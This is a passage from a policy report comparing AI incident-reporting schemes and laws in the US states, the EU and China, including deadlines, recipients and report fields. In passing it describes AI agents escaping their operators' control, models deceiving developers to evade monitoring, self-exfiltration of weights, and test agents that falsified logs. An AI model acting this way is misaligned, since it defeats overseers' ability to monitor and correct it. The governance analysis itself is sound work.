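Early alerts will sometimes be wrong, and officials who receive many false alarms will stop responding to them urgently. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than two million reports by 2023, or about 114 a day since it opened in 1975, and no office could treat each of those as an emergency. Urgent alerts therefore need a separate channel and a higher threshold than reports meant for learning. The company must also be able to withdraw an alert without penalty, or it will wait until it is certain before sending one.

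Another difficulty is that the few engineers who can stop the agent are also the people who know what to write. A large developer can have someone else fill in the page while the engineers work, but a small one may have nobody to spare. Even among the eleven companies that Sidhu and colleagues surveyed, only about half of the published frameworks described a dedicated arrangement for responding to and investigating incidents.

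For the final account, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method of analysing incidents involving AI agents, which Sidhu and colleagues summarise. An investigator considers factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as the tools it could use or malicious instructions planted in what it read; and the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request. Ezell and colleagues also specify the activity logs and system information that an investigator needs to decide which of these applied. Most of this work can wait for weeks, but somebody has to save the logs on the first night.

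### Existing frameworks against the list

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a reporting format that any government may adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its 29 criteria, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional.

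The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers fill largely from news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists the database's main fields as the date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, the alleged victims and links to the reports.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains the most detailed of the three schemes. The scheme is designed for mandatory reporting and includes near misses. Companies would have to submit technical documents on the system, the model and the training data, and the public databases mostly lack such documents.

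| An urgent report needs | Perset and colleagues | AI Incident Database | Dixon and Frase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | Optional | Alleged developer and deployer | System and model documents |
| What happened | Required | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is continuing | No field | No field | Only by leaving the end date open |
| What the system can reach | No field | No field | No field |
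| Affected parties and countries | Optional | Alleged victims | Yes |
| Containment steps | Optional | No field | Yes |
| Confidence in each statement | No field | Parties marked as alleged | No field |
| Help requested | No field | No field | No field |
| Contact | Submitter's email address | Submitter, who may be anonymous | Reporter, where relevant |

The gaps come from how the schemes were built. Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing resources: a system for classifying AI, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls, and the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 more to fill gaps. None of the four resources exists to manage an event in progress, so none had a field for one that could be carried over. Perset and colleagues also state that their framework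 offers no guidance on corrective action after an incident. Dixon and Frase include the response, but they class it as information that becomes available only afterward. They also ask for an ethical impact assessment, which no one should spend time on while an agent is still out of control in a hospital.

These are sensible choices for research, and either scheme would be easy to adapt for government use. Perset and colleagues expressly allow others to make more criteria compulsory. A government could add fields for whether the incident is continuing, what the system can reach, how sure the writer is and what help the company wants in an afternoon. Setting up a phone line that is answered at night is harder, because it requires staff and a budget. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short proposal for messages between governments, does list "containment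 status", along with the nature of the failure and a summary of the impact.

A database that depends on the news can't fill the gap, because it can record only events that are already public. In May 2026 the OECD's monitor picked up press reports that Washington and Beijing were considering talks on AI, and its automatic classifier labeled the story an "AI hazard", with death among the possible harms. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) also labels each article separately. It lists the Wall Street Journal's report as an "AI hazard" but the same story in Mint, under the same headline, as only background information. A researcher can correct such errors later, but neither label would give a duty officer anything to act on.

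Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD, CSET and Commission forms in July 2026 and traced many of the differences to a lack of agreement on what a report is for. Some forms collect enough information to explain the cause of an event, while others only flag the event for investigation. Their own principles come closest to a successor to these forms that suits both uses. The principles would limit a first report to what the writer can reasonably know: which system was involved, how people were using it, the main kinds of harm and their rough extent, and the suspected cause. Technical detail would follow.

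### Compulsory and voluntary reports

A government can require companies to report incidents or invite them to. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes a third kind, citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdogs report what they have seen, and recommends combining all three.

The best-known voluntary system is aviation's ASRS. It removes identifying details from reports, and the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. Its designers also consulted the industry early. Wei and Heim credit these features for its success, which includes revealing hazards that no other source had. Reporting is also common in aviation more generally. One study they cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's records, with at least ten smaller reporting systems supplementing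 the main one.

American railways copied the ASRS model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. The leading AI developers resemble the railways more than the airlines. They compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information. They also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that the ASRS model would transfer to AI.

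Legal duties to report produce reports that companies would not file voluntarily. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report supply 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US regulator's central database for problems with medical products. Such duties may also change companies' behaviour. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general, possibly because firms took more care. This evidence is indirect, since people may complain less for other reasons, and it concerns prevention over years rather than speed in a crisis.

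Companies also read duties narrowly. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the encryption key. When states closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. When an unclear rule required American carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects, they denied that defects existed or disputed that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether its agent had "caused" the harm. Officials can leave less room for such disputes by tying the duty to facts that an engineer can check, such as whether an agent entered an outside network without permission, rather than to a legal judgement about harm.

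Reporting duties usually cover only severe harm, but most incidents are not severe. In one hospital study, fewer than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses too, because the same failure may do damage next time, while others worry that the recipient would get too many reports to handle. Voluntary reporting of mild cases seems a reasonable compromise when the purpose is learning. Severity is a poor guide for urgent alerts, because officials may still be able to stop an intrusion that has not yet done damage.

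A voluntary route also lets people other than the developer report incidents. A study of generative AI services in the cloud found that people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Few of them would think to write to a government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported faulty products, 81 per cent had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and 10 per cent a public authority. A government that wants early notice of an AI incident will need the companies closest to users to pass on their reports.

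The case for requiring developers to report incidents is strong, because often nobody else can know what happened. A reporting duty cannot make a company look through its logs, but it does mean the company can't choose to keep quiet once somebody has looked.

### Protection for those who report

People hold back reports mainly because they fear the consequences. Wei and Heim cite a survey of health workers in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Physicians may not do what they say in a survey, but legal uncertainty and fear of liability are also among the most common reasons companies give for not reporting.

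Full anonymity can't work for an urgent report, because the recipient has to be able to call back with questions. Some people also fear being identified even when they report anonymously. A confidential report works better: the receiving office knows who sent it but doesn't pass the name on. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a national AI reporting hub in the United States. The hub would require as few details as possible, and companies that agreed to share redacted versions of their incidents would get fuller access to everyone else's.

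Confidentiality can protect the company at the expense of the people it harmed. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public, and an AI developer might use an incident report the same way, by telling only one friendly agency. The protection should therefore be limited in scope and time. The law could stop lawyers from using the first alert against the company that sent it, but let them use the logs and other evidence of what the company did. The agency could keep the alert secret until engineers have repaired the weakness, then publish the final account. Victims should still be told at once, because they need to disconnect their systems.

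Even under that arrangement, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep fewer logs if the logs can still be used in court, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) warn in the case of cyberattacks. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to preserve records. Without it, staged reporting would produce a prompt first alert but a final account with no records to support it.

Individual employees need their own protection. Any employee who disagreed with the decision to let OpenAI's suspicious test continue in June would have needed somewhere to raise the concern. Four of the eleven companies in the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, including OpenAI, explicitly describe a way for employees to do this. Croxton and colleagues would also make it illegal to retaliate against people who go to the government. Employees may be mistaken or give away secrets, but an official can check an alert with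 the company in an hour, and secrets are safer with a trained receiving office than with a newspaper.

Croxton and colleagues chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run their hub because it sets standards for companies but doesn't police them. This favours companies' trust over enforcement power, as NASA's role does in aviation. Separating the office that receives reports from the agencies that act on them can provide some of both. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff pass each one to the agency responsible. There is no such arrangement for cyberattacks. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report them, from 22 agencies, and some duplicate one another. A single number to call would be better for an engineer who discovers that an AI agent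 has escaped.

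## Reporting duties in the United States and the European Union

As of December 2026, no federal law specifically requires American AI developers to report AI incidents. California requires the developers of the largest models to report the most serious incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires incident reports from companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there, and has postponed a second reporting requirement for AI systems in sensitive uses. An American developer may therefore have to report an event to California or the EU but not to the US federal government, which is the only one of the three with a new incident channel to the Chinese government.

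### Three states, one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, have extra duties.

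Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents". The term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
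4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

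Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

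The laws also apply to companies based outside the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models people there can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. On that reading, a Chinese company with a large enough model and users in Los Angeles would have to report to California, though the state might struggle to collect a fine from it.

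Companies that only use or test somebody else's model have no duty under any of the three laws. A contractor that sees an agent escape during a developer's hacking tests can still report it, because each state must accept reports from the public.

### Deadlines, recipients and fines

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The law does not define discovery, so a company could argue that it has discovered an incident only when its lawyers conclude that the event fits one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for that argument.

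New York also allows 72 hours, starting either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The earlier date is probably the safe one, because the reasonable-belief test would be nearly pointless if a company could choose the later one. A company might still claim that choice, since only an "or" separates the two. The financial regulator that runs the scheme could settle the matter through its power to make rules.

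If engineers at a covered company learn at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has escaped their control and injured someone, the company must report to Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday but has until 16 March to report to California. A developer whose model is available in California, Illinois and New York will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, although only New York and Illinois will receive the early reports.

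All these periods start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so unread evidence in its logs does not start them. The record of the Medicare break-in sat unread for weeks. The laws also set no standard for how hard a company must look for incidents. Large developers in California must publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. New York will have the same rule from January, and Illinois from 2028.

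Each state has a faster rule for emergencies. A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone. This rule may not give a government the urgent alert it would need in a crisis, because the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. A sensible company would call the police if an escaped agent were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, but the rule might not require it to do so until a patient was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

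In California, ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services; in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; and in Illinois, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The 24-hour emergency report may go to any suitable police or public safety agency, and the laws do not require that agency to pass it on.

The three states prescribe almost the same report form, with fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form has no fields for whether the incident is continuing, what the model can still reach, or what help the company wants. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file the names of three contacts in advance, which could save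 an official an hour of searching, but the contacts need not be available at night.

Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to report, but only large developers face fines under these provisions for failing to do so. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October to search its logs. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can bring the case.

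All three states exempt these reports from public records laws. In California, a company need only report to the state, but its staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report directly to a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company may not retaliate against them. Illinois has a similar rule.

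### What reaches Washington

California and Illinois may forward incident reports to the federal government, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" and can weigh the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. None of the three states is required to forward reports, and none has a deadline for deciding whether to do so.

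No federal reporting duty exists yet, but California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a future federal rule in place of their own if it is equivalent or stricter. California would not require copies of the federal reports, while New York would require a copy when the report is sent to federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits, which Morrison Foerster identifies as a difference from the other two states.

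The federal reporting rule closest to completion concerns cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed a September 2026 target for the final version and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The review was still pending on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA had added more detail on attackers' techniques to its existing form. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

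Under the proposal, about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including health care, energy and information technology, would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. A company that already reports to another federal agency would not have to report twice if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The final rule may cover fewer organisations, because industry and members of Congress complained that the proposal was too broad.

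CIRCIA requires the victim of an incident to report it. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a large American hospital, the hospital would report the intrusion to CISA, probably without knowing that an AI system was responsible. If an American company's agent broke into a hospital in China, the company would not have to report it to CISA, because it would not itself have suffered an incident. The rule would therefore be more useful to Washington for asking Beijing about an incident than for warning Beijing of one. It could, however, cover an American developer whose model weights were stolen, because a serious loss of confidentiality is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

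Two narrower federal duties are already in force. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days. The four days are business days, counted from when the company decides that the incident matters to investors. The filing is public, so officials in Beijing could read it as soon as anyone in Washington. But if a test agent broke into a foreign clinic's systems, the company might never have to file, because the incident might not matter to investors.

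The federal government's other arrangements with AI developers are voluntary. In August 2024 the body that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST announced that the agreements would give that body access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described research and testing and did not mention incident reports. CAISI can learn from this testing that a model is good at breaking into networks without learning that a copy of the model has broken into one.

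Legislation is still needed despite President Trump's 2026 executive order on frontier models. A president can direct federal agencies by order, but can impose a duty on private companies only where a statute gives him the power. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to report on large training runs and safety test results. That order concerned what models could do, not incidents, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

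On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might well find an incident the company had missed, but none of these arrangements would by itself result in a report to the government. The accord has no legal force, so a company that did not disclose an incident would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

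The administration has also tried to limit states' power to regulate AI. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that states risked losing federal broadband money if they did not comply with a new executive order. New York finished its law three months later, and Illinois passed its own in July. An executive order alone cannot override state laws, but Congress can override them, including SB 53. If it did so without creating a federal reporting duty, the United States would lose its only reporting rules written for AI incidents.

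### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one definition of a serious incident and two separate duties to report it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
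- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that offer these models in the EU must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

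The only deadline in Article 55 is "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 but has to show its compliance in another way.

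Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights ("self-exfiltration"), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Several researchers recommend this kind of staged reporting. The first report also includes the company's response so far and its suggestions for the authorities, neither of which is included in the American state forms.

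The code's reporting periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. If a developer hears about an attack but doesn't yet know that its own agents carried it out, no deadline applies yet. This is fair to the developer, which can't report a connection it hasn't made, but it leaves attribution, often the slowest step, without a time limit.

The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or that control critical infrastructure. Their providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. They have at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, ten days if it involves a death, and two if it involves a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report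 first. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. After receiving a report, the authority must immediately notify the Commission.

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, interprets "indirectly" broadly. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The system's provider would have to report this even though the doctor made the decision. Under the state laws, an American company could more easily dispute whether its model had "caused" an injury.

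Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, its reporting duty will in practice probably wait for the same dates. Article 55, which matters more for frontier developers, is not postponed.

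The EU's counterpart to CIRCIA, the NIS2 directive, is already law. It requires hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant cyber incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The early warning must state whether they suspect a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries, both of which a foreign ministry would want to know on the first day.

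### The regimes compared

In the table, "large" means a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The column for CIRCIA describes the proposed rule.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | CIRCIA | EU Article 55 and code | EU Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Expected early 2027 | 2 August 2025 | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
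| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Organisations in 16 sectors | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incident |
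| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | No undue delay; under the code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days at most |
| Starting point | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief; payment of the ransom | Under the code, knowing that the model was involved | Becoming aware of the incident |
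| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | CISA | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, large only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large only | Subpoena, with enforcement in court | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Set by each member state |
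| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Duty of confidentiality | Duty of confidentiality |
| Onward to a federal or EU body | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Already federal | Already an EU body | Required |
| Onward to a foreign government | No provision | Unclear | No provision | No express provision | Allowed with a confidentiality arrangement | Allowed with a confidentiality arrangement |

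### Harm, near misses, tests and other countries

The American state laws require more harm than the European ones before a report is due. If an AI agent shut down a port's computers for a week and cost shippers $900 million, the state laws would not count this as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer. Under the AI Act, the same losses could qualify as serious harm to property. The closure might also count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but the disruption must be both serious and "irreversible", and a port that reopens after a week has arguably recovered.

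The second kind of critical safety incident, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", can be read in more than one way. The natural reading requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator could instead argue that the risk materialises as soon as the dangerous event begins, so a first injury from a biological weapon would be enough. The company will be the first to decide which reading applies, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the narrower one.

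The laws differ most clearly in how they treat stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's best model, the three state laws would not require the company to report the theft until it led to death or bodily injury. SB 53's chapter on protecting employees has a second definition of a critical safety incident, under which damage to property is also enough, but that definition does not govern the company's duty to report. If the company had signed the European code, it would have to report the theft to the EU within five days. It would not have to tell the US federal government unless CIRCIA or one of the narrower federal duties applied, although a government would surely want to know that a rival state could now run the model.

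None of the AI laws requires companies to report near misses in general. The state laws come closest with their fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, whether or not anyone is harmed. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. California's emergency office found that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. That finding is easy to understand for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was killed or injured. The fourth kind is harder to rule out, because the agents falsified logs during a test of hacking rather than of deception.

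Signatories of the European code should include related near misses when they explain a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not require a report. Cyber rules cover near misses somewhat better. CIRCIA's proposed trigger does not require harm to people, but it excludes attacks that a victim blocks completely, because an intruder must have put information or a system in jeopardy. NIS2 goes further and includes incidents capable of causing severe disruption, so an intruder who had reached a hospital's controls but not yet used them could trigger a warning.

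The American state laws cover internal use of a model well, at least on paper. They apply before a model is released, and the reporting form has a specific question about internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries may alert officials to the danger of an escape, but they are far too infrequent for reporting one. Death or injury caused by loss of control during a test must be reported as it would be in any other use, because the exception for tests applies only to deception that the test was meant to provoke.

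The position in the EU is less certain. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore argue that Article 55 does not cover an agent that escapes from a private test of an unreleased model. The code's signatories accept that managing systemic risk covers development before release, so the argument is weaker for them. The exception for real-world tests might also apply once the agent has entered other people's networks.

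Military systems mostly fall outside these rules. The American definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a navy's AI system misread a radar signal and nearly started a battle, AI reporting laws in California and the EU would probably not require the developer to report it. The armed forces would presumably hear of it through their own chain of command, but civilian officials running an AI incident channel might not.

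The state laws can cover harm in another country because their thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage do not require that these happen in the United States. New York's act, however, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Under Article 73, the report goes to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so a report about an incident in China has no obvious recipient. Article 55 has no such territorial rule, and the AI Office could receive a report about harm in China if the model was also available in Europe.

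### Passing a report to another government

SB 53 allows California to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Illinois has nearly the same list of recipients. Both lists omit foreign governments, so a warning to another country based on such a report would have to go through the federal government. Neither state specifies what federal officials may do with the report, or whether they must ask the company before telling another country.

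New York's phrase "other governmental entities" could include a foreign ministry if read literally. The context suggests it means American agencies, and a New York financial regulator is unlikely to conduct its own diplomacy with China. But a company deciding how much to put in its report might reasonably want clearer wording.

Article 78 of the AI Act explicitly allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in a country outside the EU if they have an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Any exchange must also comply with relevant international and trade agreements. The rule gives companies some idea of where their reports might go, but it would be of little use in an emergency involving China unless officials had already negotiated such an arrangement.

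## Reporting duties in China

No known Chinese law in force in December 2026 requires companies to report AI incidents as such. A company must report an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident if it does enough damage to networks or data. Most companies then have four hours to report, and the deadline is one hour where critical infrastructure is involved. Both deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones. These rules probably do not apply if an AI system escapes its operators' control without damaging a network.

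### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which sets out how officials should prepare for and handle emergencies of every kind. The text Xinhua published sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order. Accidents include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, but AI does not appear in any of the four categories. "AI security" appears only in a list of things the authorities should monitor, along with the weather, crop pests and unusual movements in financial markets. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, therefore overstates the plan's treatment of AI when it says the plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks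 and epidemics.

The published text of the plan also does not name an agency to handle AI incidents. Xinhua published only the plan's "main contents", so an unpublished passage might name one. China's leaders were nonetheless paying attention to AI risks. According to AI Safety in China, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on 28 February that classed these risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food safety.

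Officials would therefore have to fit an AI incident into an existing category. This should often be possible, because the lists are open-ended and an emergency is any sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, officials could treat it as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan assigns to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office. That is the Party's name for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of AI services. If somebody used a model to make a pathogen, the National Health Commission would probably take charge, and it might not learn for some time that AI was involved.

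The organisation involved in an emergency must report truthfully to the local Party committee or government, ask for any support it needs and send updates. Local officials then report upwards. Emergencies other than threats to public order have four grades: general, relatively large, major and especially major. Officials must immediately report any event that could become major or especially major, whatever its current grade. This rule suits an AI incident that is still unfolding, provided that a local official recognises how serious it could become.

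### Cybersecurity incidents

The CAC's binding National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They add detail to existing duties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, such as a chatbot developer or a hospital with a booking system. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) notes that this includes foreign companies.

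The CAC, in its published answers to reporters, defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error or a software fault, so it makes no difference whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent.

Operators must report incidents graded "relatively large" or above. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Measures do not explain how operators should report "general" incidents. An annex sets numerical thresholds for each grade, and meeting any one of them is normally enough to place an incident in that grade. The figures below come from the CAC's December 2023 draft of the annex. The final version may differ, though it kept the threshold of one million people for leaks of personal data.

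| | Relatively large | Major | Especially major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| People whose water, energy or transport is affected | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |

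Operators of critical infrastructure have at most one hour to report an incident to the police and to the department that oversees their sector. If the incident is major or especially major, that department then has half an hour to tell the national police authority and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Central government bodies have two hours to report to their own cyberspace office, and everyone else has four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office. Either office then has one hour to report major and especially major incidents to the CAC. A major incident at an ordinary company should therefore reach the CAC within five hours of the company becoming aware of it, and one at a power station within an hour and a half.

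Reports of an incident graded "relatively large" might go no further than the province, because the deadlines for reporting onwards cover only the top two grades. The grades are based on damage, so an intrusion that cost a hospital six million yuan would not require onward reporting, even if the intruder was a foreign AI agent and the central government urgently needed to know.

In its required contents, a Chinese report is closer to an urgent alert than the American state forms are. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English version of the Measures, lists the systems involved, the impact so far, the steps taken, likely further harm, clues about the attacker and any request for help. A company that cannot yet assess the cause or the likely course of events may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must report important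 new findings immediately and send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. One item in the translation is "environmental protection at the incident site", which probably means preserving evidence.

The Measures also require operators to write into their contracts that firms providing security or maintenance must tell them about incidents. Members of the public can report incidents too, by calling 12387 or using a website, email, fax or two WeChat services. CNCERT, the national internet emergency response centre, runs these channels.

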